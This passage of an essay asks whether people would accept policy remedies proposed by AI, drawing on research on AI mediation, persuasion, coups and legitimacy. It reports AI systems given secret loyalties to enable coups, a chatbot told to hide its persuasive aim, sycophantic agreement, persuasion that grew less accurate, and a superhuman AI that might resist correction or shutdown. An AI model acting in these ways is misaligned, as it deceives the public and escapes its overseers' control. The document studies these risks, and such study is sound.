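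Mistakes add to the danger. Suppose ten governments all want what is best for the world, but each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that geoengineering is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. If all ten consulted the same AI, the chance of a mistaken launch might fall towards 10 per cent, but no government would be likely to notice a mistake.

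No country has tried solar geoengineering on a large scale, which suggests that acting alone is harder than the price implies. A country would have to keep the aircraft flying for decades, and other countries could threaten it with sanctions or attack. If the flights stopped suddenly, much of the warming they had masked would return within a few years. Even small experiments have met resistance. Harvard researchers cancelled a balloon test flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from groups including the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after an American start-up released a few balloons there.

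A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population. Amodei suggests that "one or a few centralized actions" using gene drives could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, instead of a campaign to treat millions of people. Health workers would not need to persuade each patient, but each government's decision would matter far more. In August 2025, Burkina Faso ordered Target Malaria, a research project working towards gene drives, to stop its work in the country. If a neighbouring country released gene-drive mosquitoes, they could cross the border even if Burkina Faso had not agreed.

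A country that acts first causes less trouble when the effects stay mostly within its borders. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in 2004, and dozens of countries followed. Singapore approved the sale of cultivated meat in 2020, more than two years before the United States did. If one country tried an AI's proposal, others could see the effects and copy it without first agreeing on a common policy.

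### When rivals leave no choice

People sometimes adopt a technology they dislike because a competitor has it. Suppose two law firms would both rather train young lawyers than replace them with AI. If neither uses AI, each earns $10 million a year. If only one does, it earns $14 million and the other earns $4 million. If both do, competition pushes down their fees and each earns $8 million. Each firm earns more by using AI whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and earn less than before. Their clients may welcome the change because they pay lower fees.

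This is a collective action problem, but here it causes adoption instead of preventing it. The two firms could avoid it by agreeing not to use AI, if they could enforce the agreement and competition law allowed it. A third firm could still undermine the agreement by entering the market and using AI.

Rivalry between states can have the same effect, as it did in Russia after the Crimean War. Many of the Japanese rebels who overthrew the shogun in the 1860s had wanted to drive foreigners out of the country. Once in power, they built railways, introduced conscription and hired thousands of foreign experts because they feared that Japan would otherwise fall under foreign control.

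But competition favours whatever strengthens the adopter, which may not be what solves a social problem. Armies have a reason to buy autonomous weapons and firms have a reason to automate, but competition gives governments little reason to tax carbon, or farms to treat chickens better, since rivals that don't may have lower costs. A world that relied on competition to spread AI's proposals would probably adopt the military and commercial ones first.

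### Governing without consent

Governments have usually needed the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection against coups.

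Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI might enable a coup. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him and won't refuse an order. Someone involved in building an AI could give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep once governments and armies depended on it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. The researchers propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, test it for hidden loyalties, and share access to the best systems among several institutions that can check one another.

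No such coup has taken place, so the argument depends on what future systems might do. But its account of past coups is sound, and the first route requires only that AI become a good substitute for soldiers and officials. AI that could carry out complex remedies for a government could probably also help it rule.

People could also lose influence without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose bargaining power. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated and content. Companies could also use their wealth to change laws and shape public opinion,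 so a loss of influence in one area would speed up losses in the others.

One objection is that people can keep political power without doing useful work. Most pensioners in rich democracies have left the workforce, yet they receive generous benefits, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voting rights have depended on rulers needing their citizens. Pensioners also have younger allies who work, pay taxes and expect to grow old. It isn't clear how long the right to vote would protect a population in which hardly anyone had economic or military value, since no such democracy has existed.

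If either account is right, premise 4 could become less true as AI improves. Governments would need less agreement, but they would impose the remedies that suited whoever controlled the AI. A ruler who no longer needed the public could quickly impose a disputed carbon tax, but he might equally decide that oil money was more useful to him. Amodei has become more doubtful about how societies will handle such power, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls it "deeply unclear" whether their social and political systems are mature enough to wield it.

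### What refusal is worth

Refusal can be an obstacle, but it also protects people from remedies that are harmful or unjust. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, declined to approve the sedative thalidomide because she thought the evidence of its safety was too weak. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but in only a small number in the United States. During India's state of emergency in 1975–77, by contrast, officials trying to reduce population growth could override people who objected. They sterilised millions, many of whom had been threatened with losing pay, housing or other benefits. Expert approval did not protect these people, since experts in several rich countries had encouraged India to control its population.

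Some harmful remedies spread because they did not need general agreement. In the 1920s the American engineer Thomas Midgley helped invent leaded petrol, which stopped engines from knocking, and the refrigerants that later damaged the ozone layer. Both products solved a problem for their buyers but also harmed people who had never bought them.

A power to refuse remedies is worth having if it prevents more harm than the good it blocks. Suppose an AI proposes 100 remedies, of which 90 would each do one unit of good and ten would do harm. Public opposition blocks half of the harmful remedies and, by mistake, 30 per cent of the good ones. Society loses 27 units of good and avoids five harmful remedies, so opposition is worthwhile if a harmful remedy does more than 5.4 units of damage on average (27 ÷ 5). If a better AI made only two harmful proposals in 100, opposition would block 29.4 units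 of good and prevent one harmful remedy, which would have to do more than 29.4 units of damage to justify the opposition.

A more reliable AI therefore weakens the case for refusal, but only if people have good reason to believe that it is reliable. The case for refusal remains strong when a remedy could do enormous or permanent damage, as geoengineering could. It is weaker for a congestion charge, which a city can abolish if it fails. The numbers also rest on the assumption that everyone would agree on what counts as harm. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* says it is too simple to dismiss scepticism about nuclear power as hostility to science. Someone who objects to leaving waste for future generations may have made no factual mistake.

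It also matters who is harmed by a refusal. A patient who turns down a cancer drug bears most of the harm herself, so there is a strong case for letting her decide even if she is wrong. When homeowners block a tower of flats, the harm falls on people who would have lived there. Florida's ban on cultivated meat stops willing customers from buying it, while everyone else was already free to refuse it. People can defend a general right to say no without defending every veto, and an AI's remedies would spread much further if people could refuse them for themselves but needed a better reason to refuse them for others.

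## Can AI help people who disagree settle on a remedy?

People can settle on a disputed remedy if they find a version they can all accept, or if enough of them change their minds. Researchers have tested AI both as a mediator that looks for common ground and as an advocate that argues for one side. In most of their experiments, participants gave up nothing by agreeing.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. Groups of about five spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

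1. Each person privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines these rankings in a simulated election.
4. The group members rank the leading drafts themselves, then each privately criticises the winner.
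5. The system writes new drafts that respond to the criticisms, and the group ranks those too.

Arrow's theorem applies to every voting rule, including the one in step 3. But it causes the most trouble when people have to choose from a fixed list of options that divides them. An AI that can write new options may find one that everybody ranks near the top, and almost any sensible rule will then select it.

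Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by asking one member of each of 75 groups to write the group's statements. These mediators were not professionals, but they received some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The groups chose the machine's statements over the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The comparison left out the criticism stage.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers scored each group by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person changing sides in a group of five can move the score by 40, so the effect is roughly equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer. But views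 converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation rather than from the AI itself. The AI's main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds and could serve many more groups than human mediators could.

A mediator can also produce agreement by ignoring the minority. Minority opinions had about 29 per cent of the weight in the machine's first drafts, in proportion to the minority's numbers, and about 36 per cent in the revised drafts. Even so, people moved towards the majority's position more often than away from it.

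Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not move. The researchers measured views only immediately before and after the discussions, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. Most of the change in policy views after the weekend in Dallas, which used human moderators, had disappeared within ten months.

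Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, suggest that participants, who knew an algorithm had written the statements, may have trusted it because they wrongly thought its design was objective. If so, the machine might do worse among people who understood how its designers had trained it.

### What newer mediators have achieved

The Habermas Machine used a language model from 2022, and current models could probably write better statements. Independent researchers seem to have put less effort into repeating the study than into testing other forms of mediation, which have had mixed results.

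AI helped most clearly on a task that had a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to pick the best candidate. Those with an AI facilitator chose correctly 57 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for groups that worked alone. A facilitator that good would be useful for factual disagreements, such as whether a carbon tax would drive factories abroad, but disputes over values have no correct answer.

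In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI facilitators help people agree on priorities. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities, and the researchers used their decisions to allocate a real $7,200. Across two experiments with 879 people, the AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. Most groups agreed closely without help, which left little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having the AI, often because they felt it included everyone, although it did not make their shares of the conversation more equal.

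The facilitators did change where some of the money went. Groups with one of them gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points smaller than groups without AI did. That facilitator had no instruction to favour any charity, and it did not make people agree more. Parisi and colleagues think the shift happened partly because the AI kept repeating unusual proposals in its summaries, which made them seem like natural starting points.

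AI may also help before a discussion begins. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had some participants spend seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Each participant then joined two other people to discuss a policy such as work requirements for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Across 391 groups, the chatbot raised the quality of discussion by 0.31 standard deviations compared with watching an unrelated video. It also did better than written instructions that posed similar questions. The benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. But quality here meant things like giving reasons and respecting counterarguments, which a group can do without reaching agreement.

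All these systems require people's time. If a thousand citizens each wrote 65 words, the average in the Habermas Machine study, one person would need more than four hours to read it all. An AI can read it almost instantly, but the citizens must still write, read the drafts and respond. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save a great deal of time, but people who hadn't taken part would not have had the chance to change their minds, and might reject what their representatives accepted.

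### Agreement before anyone sees the bill

In the citizens' assembly, support for reaching net zero emissions rose from 75 to 80 per cent. No one in the assembly had to pay a carbon tax, and the result does not mean that 80 per cent would accept one of $60 a tonne.

In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the fast-growing city of Bowling Green, asked residents what they wanted over the next 25 years. People posted ideas on a website and voted on other people's, and Google's Sensemaker tool sorted the results. Woodruff and Carlson report in *How a Kentucky community is using AI* that nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes, and that over half the proposals won 80 per cent agreement. The county's top official, Doug Gorman, thought it helped that voters didn't know who had suggested each idea.

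Residents strongly supported more affordable housing, but they were divided over rent regulation, mandates and using taxes to provide it. They overwhelmingly wanted more pavements and safer crossings, but were less enthusiastic about projects that would require large tax increases or take space from cars. They agreed much more about goals than about remedies, which is some reason to doubt that an AI can turn agreement on goals into agreement on remedies. The participants had volunteered, so they may not have been typical of the county.

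The evidence that the consultation changed a decision is weak. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents' ideas*, Gorman said that redeveloping the riverfront had emerged as a clear priority and that the county had asked the federal government for money on that basis. The county might have asked for the money without the consultation.

Taiwan offers a stronger case. In 2015, its government invited people to discuss the ride-hailing company Uber on Polis, the same voting platform that Warren County later used. Polis groups people who vote alike and highlights proposals that are popular in every group, but it has no language model of its own. Taxi drivers and Uber's customers had opposing interests, but they shared some demands, including proper insurance and fair treatment of drivers. The government used the results in writing its 2016 rules for ride-hailing,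 though Uber never fully accepted them. The company resisted some of the requirements and briefly left Taiwan in 2017, then returned to work with licensed car rental firms.

### An AI that learned to win votes

Raphael Koster and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to share out a common pool of money among players, an approach they called Democratic AI. Their experiment came closer to a real decision, because players' earnings depended on the rule they chose. They compared the AI's rule with three others that correspond to familiar political positions.

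Suppose one player has ten coins and gives five, while three others have two coins each and give both. The pool of 11 coins grows by 60 per cent to 17.6. The three rules divide it like this:

| Share the pool | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| by number of coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| by fraction of own coins given | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The third rule is best for the poorer players in this round, but it gives the richer player little reason to contribute, and without his coins the pool shrinks. The AI's version dealt with this by returning almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half their coins.

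The players' votes for the AI's rule are better evidence than endorsement of a statement, because the voters accepted real, if small, consequences. But if the richest player had held a veto, as a wealthy country can in climate talks, he could have insisted on the second rule or refused to play. Democratic AI found a rule that most players preferred, which is a different task from finding one that nobody will block.

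### When common ground hides a conflict

In what Sunstein calls incompletely theorized agreements, people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. A mediator's statement can instead win agreement on a general aim while leaving open what to do. Everyone may endorse cutting emissions "while protecting vulnerable households", then disagree about who counts as vulnerable. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record disagreement as well as agreement, and that people may endorse one because they consider the process fair. They also found that people's own positions, measured separately, moved closer together, so vague wording cannot explain the whole effect.

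Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a machine designed to maximise consensus may conflict with free deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted discussion organised around reaching consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the idea of democracy that the designers built into the machine.

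Choosing a voting rule involves a value judgment. Suppose four people rate draft A at 9 out of 10 and a fifth rates it at 2, while all five rate draft B at 7. A has the higher total, 38 against 35, but B is better for the least satisfied person. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine could favor either the highest total or the least satisfied person. They see this as an advantage because the public can inspect and change the rule. But someone still has to choose it, and people who disagree about A and B may disagree about the rule too.

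*Generative Social Choice* (2023) proposes a method meant to represent a disagreement without resolving it. Ordinary voting theory starts with a short list of options. In this method, language models write the options, which are statements drawn from people's own words, and a rule with mathematical guarantees selects a set of them. If five statements are to represent 100 people, each should represent about 20. The rule is designed to prevent 20 people from all being assigned statements they consider worse than good when there is a possible statement they would all rate as good.

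In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 people said that one of five such statements captured their view mostly or perfectly. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the method to allow for the language model's mistakes and tried it on proposals for improving a city. A legislature would learn more about public opinion from five honest statements than from a single compromise, but it would still have to choose among the five.

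A more practical difficulty is that many disputes are between organisations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that deliberation among randomly chosen citizens relies on disinterested individuals exchanging reasons, and so doesn't reflect how real publics work. In the Golden Rice case, five Filipino citizens might have agreed on a statement within 15 minutes, but Greenpeace and Masipag could still have gone to court.

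### Changing minds by conversation

An AI can also argue with people directly, whereas a mediator leaves them to persuade themselves or each other. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had a chatbot answer that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker rated over 99 per cent of a sample of the chatbot's claims as true.

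This result counts against the idea that strongly held views must rest on fixed values, because many people had assumed that evidence couldn't change conspiracy believers' minds. Later trials have supported the result. But whether the moon landings happened is a factual question, so the same method may not work on the ethics of abortion.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of disputes. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Agreement with the model's side rose by about 8 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as possible, and by nearly 11 when they told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. Models told to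 appeal to the person's moral values were less persuasive than those told only to be persuasive.

A stream of apparent facts changed people's political opinions more than moral appeals did, which suggests that those opinions depend a good deal on what people believe to be true. But some of the claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Costello's chatbot shows that an AI can persuade people honestly, but a campaign that trained its AI only to win arguments would probably get one that misled people more often. Support won that way might collapse once people saw what the remedy did.

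The effects on political opinion also fade. A month after one conversation with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about two fifths of the change remained, or around 4 points on the scale. That is enough to win over only people already close to the middle. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, outperformed skilled human persuaders, but only 14 per cent of its effect on attitudes was left when the researchers contacted people again that September. In an experiment that compared the model with professional fundraisers, neither had a detectable effect on whether people made a new donation about four and a half months later.

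An honest advocate could therefore help a remedy win a single vote, such as a referendum, more easily than maintain support for twenty years. A temporary change of mind might be enough for a remedy like Stockholm's congestion charge, which only needed to survive until people were used to it.

The remedy's opponents can use the same tools. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one by generating at least 12 possible replies each time and using the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so an oil company and a climate campaign could both afford one. If both reached the same voters, their effects might largely cancel out. Even then, the status quo would tend to have the advantage, because a new policy needs the support of every veto player and its opponents may need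 to win over only one.

Secret persuasion seems to be much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an attempt to use AI to shift people's views on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One open conversation had about ten times the effect. So an AI's influence depends on whether people are willing to argue with it, and most people won't do that for every issue on the ballot.

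### If everyone asks the same AI

Even without any campaign, chatbots might bring people closer together because so many people now consult them. The historian Stephen Mihm compares them to the few American television networks of the 1950s, which gave most viewers much the same account of the news. In *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet* (2026), he argues that models trained on huge collections of text tend to give the conventional answer, which could reduce polarisation but also create a new kind of groupthink.

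Relying on the same AI can make a group's decisions much less accurate, even if the AI is well informed. Suppose 101 citizens vote on whether a new drug is safe, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, because their mistakes mostly cancel out. If they all follow an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, each citizen will be right more often, but the majority will be right only 90 per cent of the time. Real citizens share newspapers and friends, so their judgements are not fully independent and the loss of accuracy would be smaller. An AI that was right 99 per cent of the time would also do better than the independent majority.

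Questions of value may have no right answer, and the danger is that unusual views disappear before anyone has considered them. An AI trained on European writing from 1700 would probably have presented slavery as a matter on which sensible people agreed. There is some evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike. When Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave writers story ideas from a language model, readers rated the stories as more creative, but the stories also resembled one another more. Nobody has yet shown a similar narrowing of political opinion across a whole country. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times found that chatbots nudged users towards moderate positions in line with expert opinion, but UnHerd points out that those users were simulated by language models.

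Chatbots can also fail in the opposite way, by agreeing too readily. Developers train them partly on users' ratings, and users like to hear that they are right. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) that a chatbot may therefore agree with each person in turn, so both opponents leave more confident and neither learns why the other disagrees. In a small test of two models on disputed moral questions, they found that the models often shifted towards the user's view without giving a good reason. They want chatbots to point out conflicts of values and to change position only in response to an argument.

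How people ask a chatbot about an issue may affect whether it moderates their views or reinforces them. A voter who asks for the arguments about nuclear power will probably get a conventional summary, but if the voter begins by saying that reactors are a crime against future generations, the chatbot may largely agree.

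## Would people accept a remedy that an AI proposed?

In most persuasion experiments, the AI argued for policies that people had devised. An advanced AI might devise the policy itself, and voters would probably find out. A government could present a carbon tax as the work of the best planner ever built, and its opponents could tell voters that a machine had decided to raise their heating bills.

### The same words under different labels

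In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale. It rose about 1 point more with the human label than with the AI label, which could be chance, and the true gap is probably no more than 3 points. Older people reacted worse to the AI label. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, so the result may not apply to nuclear power or abortion.

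Labels also made no difference in conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent one. The label probably made no difference because nearly everyone could tell that they were talking to an AI anyway. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a particular side and hide its aim. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points, and they wanted tougher penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning the aim from the effect of learning that it was hidden. A government that openly presented an AI's proposal would have no hidden aim to disclose, so it might lose less support.

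Earlier research found that people sometimes discount advice from algorithms and sometimes favor it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found *algorithm aversion*, in which people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even when it was more accurate than a person. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found *algorithm appreciation*, in which people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible if people begin with high expectations of algorithms and forgive their errors less readily. An AI with an excellent record could then lose a lot of trust after one conspicuous failure.

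An AI's advice can sway people's moral judgments. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. When an unnamed "moral advisor" argued for pushing him, 75 per cent said it would be right, compared with 18 per cent when the adviser argued against. When the same advice came from ChatGPT, the figures were 70 and 27 per cent. ChatGPT's slightly smaller influence could be due to chance. Giving the recommendation without the arguments made no clear difference for either adviser.

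People who followed ChatGPT's advice nevertheless rated its moral authority lower than other people rated the adviser's. In a separate experiment with 2,610 people, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that warning users about an AI's tendency to flatter them slightly reduced their trust in it but barely weakened the effect of its advice. Surveys of attitudes to AI may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond to a particular proposal.

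### When an AI seems to take sides

Americans have become warier of AI while using it more. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey in which 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of American adults used chatbots by February 2026, but 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly.

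Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were concerned about AI in June 2025. The parties differ more in their trust in the institutions responsible for AI. In the February 2026 survey, 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Two years earlier, the figures were 54 per cent for Democrats and 70 per cent for Republicans. The change of party in the White House probably explains much of this reversal. Democrats and Republicans distrusted AI companies equally in 2024, but by 2026 65 per cent of Democrats distrusted them, compared with 53 per cent of Republicans.

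Many Americans also see a leftward slant in the answers of various AI models, according to research described in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025). In July 2025, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether accusations of political bias make a chatbot less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on an issue such as the benefits of rent control, and had ChatGPT try to change their minds while staying truthful. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party and saw a photograph of Sam Altman with one of its politicians. This warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent. Among people who saw it, 22 per cent dropped or reversed their view, compared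 with 34 per cent of those who didn't. People who saw the warning also wrote more, argued harder and became less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information about policy.

Most of the persuasive effect survived a single short message, but that is a mild attack compared with years of hostile campaigning. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes apparent neutrality as a brittle foundation for an AI's authority, and these results support that description. If one party adopts an AI's housing plan as its own, the other party may attack the AI as well as the plan.

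Voters might respond by choosing an AI that shares their politics. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that when people were offered a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot to check facts, 89 per cent of liberals and 64 per cent of conservatives chose the one that shared their leaning. This could deepen disputes, but it might also help settle some. If the AI that conservatives trusted and the AI that liberals trusted both recommended the same housing plan, the plan would be harder to dismiss as biased. Nobody seems to have tested this on a real policy.

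### Good advice and the right to decide

Someone can believe that an AI's plan is the best available and still deny that the AI is entitled to impose it. That person accepts the AI's *competence* but not its *legitimacy*, meaning its right to decide. Similarly, a doctor may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but that gives her no right to control his meals.

The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But even when asked to assume that AI decided more accurately than people, 66 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The sample was young and recruited online, so it probably understates resistance among the general public.

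Much of this resistance may have little to do with AI. When people were asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 4 per cent chose to have an AI decide for them, and only 8 per cent chose to have another person decide. Half wanted an AI to help them understand the issues so that they could decide for themselves. For local spending, more people wanted help from an AI than from a person.

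Respondents in other surveys draw a similar line between advice and decisions. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in Britain and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly opposed handing decisions to it. In the United States, 60 per cent opposed giving AI any role in decisions about governing the country, while 74 per cent accepted a role for it in weather forecasting, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025).

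People object less when AI has only part of the say. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites research in which more than 60 per cent of people approved of a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. It also describes actual mayoral elections in Tama, a Japanese city of about 150,000 people. A candidate who promised to let AI guide the city's policy won about 4,000 votes in 2018, and the "AI mayor" won only 516 in 2022.

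People also doubt that governments would use AI fairly. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey across its member countries, mostly rich democracies. On average, 43 per cent of respondents were confident that AI would help their government tailor services to people's needs, but only 35 per cent expected fair treatment and 34 per cent expected officials to be open about how they used AI. A more capable AI could improve services without doing much to address the concerns about fairness and openness.

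Hüholt (2026) found that people were more willing to delegate a moral decision to an AI than to another person. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), people accepted an AI more readily as an enforcer of moral rules than as a maker of moral decisions. When considering it as an enforcer, 35 per cent mentioned its lack of ulterior motives, about twice as many as when considering it as a decision-maker. People might therefore accept an AI most readily where they agree on a rule but suspect one another of bending it, as they might with emissions limits.

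### Rost's six conditions for authority

Public opinion can change, so it can't settle whether an AI ought to have authority. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an AI far more capable than any person or institution, with power to make binding decisions in a limited area, such as whether countries are complying with a treaty. He assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do its job and that people retain a legal right to dissolve the arrangement. He then applies six conditions, drawn mostly from political theory:

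| Condition | What it requires | The difficulty with a far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can judge the reasons for its decisions | They may be unable to follow its reasoning |
| Accountability | Overseers can see its work, demand explanations and penalise failure | They may not recognise a bad explanation |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | It may be able to resist |
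| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | Its ability gives it unchecked power, even if it never abuses that power |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government can't | It can do almost everything better, so its remit keeps growing |
| Resilience | Government can carry on if it fails | Too much depends on one system |

Rost thinks technical progress might remove the difficulties with accountability and corrigibility, but that the other four would remain for any AI of this kind. Better institutions might help with two of those four, for example several AIs that check one another and an independent body that enforces limits on their authority. He thinks the last two, legitimacy and non-domination, would require new political theory, because existing theories assume that rulers and the ruled can understand one another.

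His comparison with central banks shows why the gap in ability matters. Elected politicians let unelected experts set interest rates, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and eventually appoint a new one. If the bank's reasoning is hard to follow, the other checks still work. With a far more capable AI, every check would depend on people's ability to evaluate its work, so all of them could fail at once.

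Rost considers the objection that he has rigged the test by judging a superhuman AI against theories written for human rulers. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same conditions, so the test doesn't fail everything. This only partly answers the objection, because none of those institutions is far more intelligent than everyone who oversees it.

More importantly, Rost's argument concerns an AI that makes decisions, whereas most remedies could reach the public as proposals. Voters can understand a carbon tax of $60 a tonne, try it and repeal it without following the simulations that led an AI to recommend it. Rost himself suggests restricting an AI that makes decisions to areas where people can judge it by results. His worry is stronger for remedies that people can't easily test or reverse, such as geoengineering, because they would have to rely on the AI's forecast.

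*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that even a correct decision can seem arbitrary if nobody can explain it, answer for it or reconsider it. A minister who adopts an AI's proposal can at least answer for the decision and reconsider it.

### Brands's budget bot and the military bases

Brands proposes a way to use an AI's advice without giving it the final say. The budget committee of the House of Representatives would have a bot called Plato, which would find out what every affected group wanted, weigh how many people held each view and how strongly, simulate possible budgets, and recommend one. Ideally, the committee would agree in advance to accept or reject the budget without amending it. Legislators could tell an angry interest group that Plato had judged the budget best for the country overall.

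Congress has used a similar method to close military bases. In the decade after 1977, it closed no major base, because members fought to protect the jobs in their districts. Suppose ten districts each have a base that the army no longer needs. Closing a base costs its district $30 million and saves taxpayers $50 million, or $5 million per district. A member who exempts her own base makes her district $25 million better off. But if all ten members win exemptions, no base closes, and each district forgoes $20 million, which is its $50 million share of the total savings minus the $30 million cost of losing its base. When the members have to vote on all ten closures together, each has a reason to vote yes.

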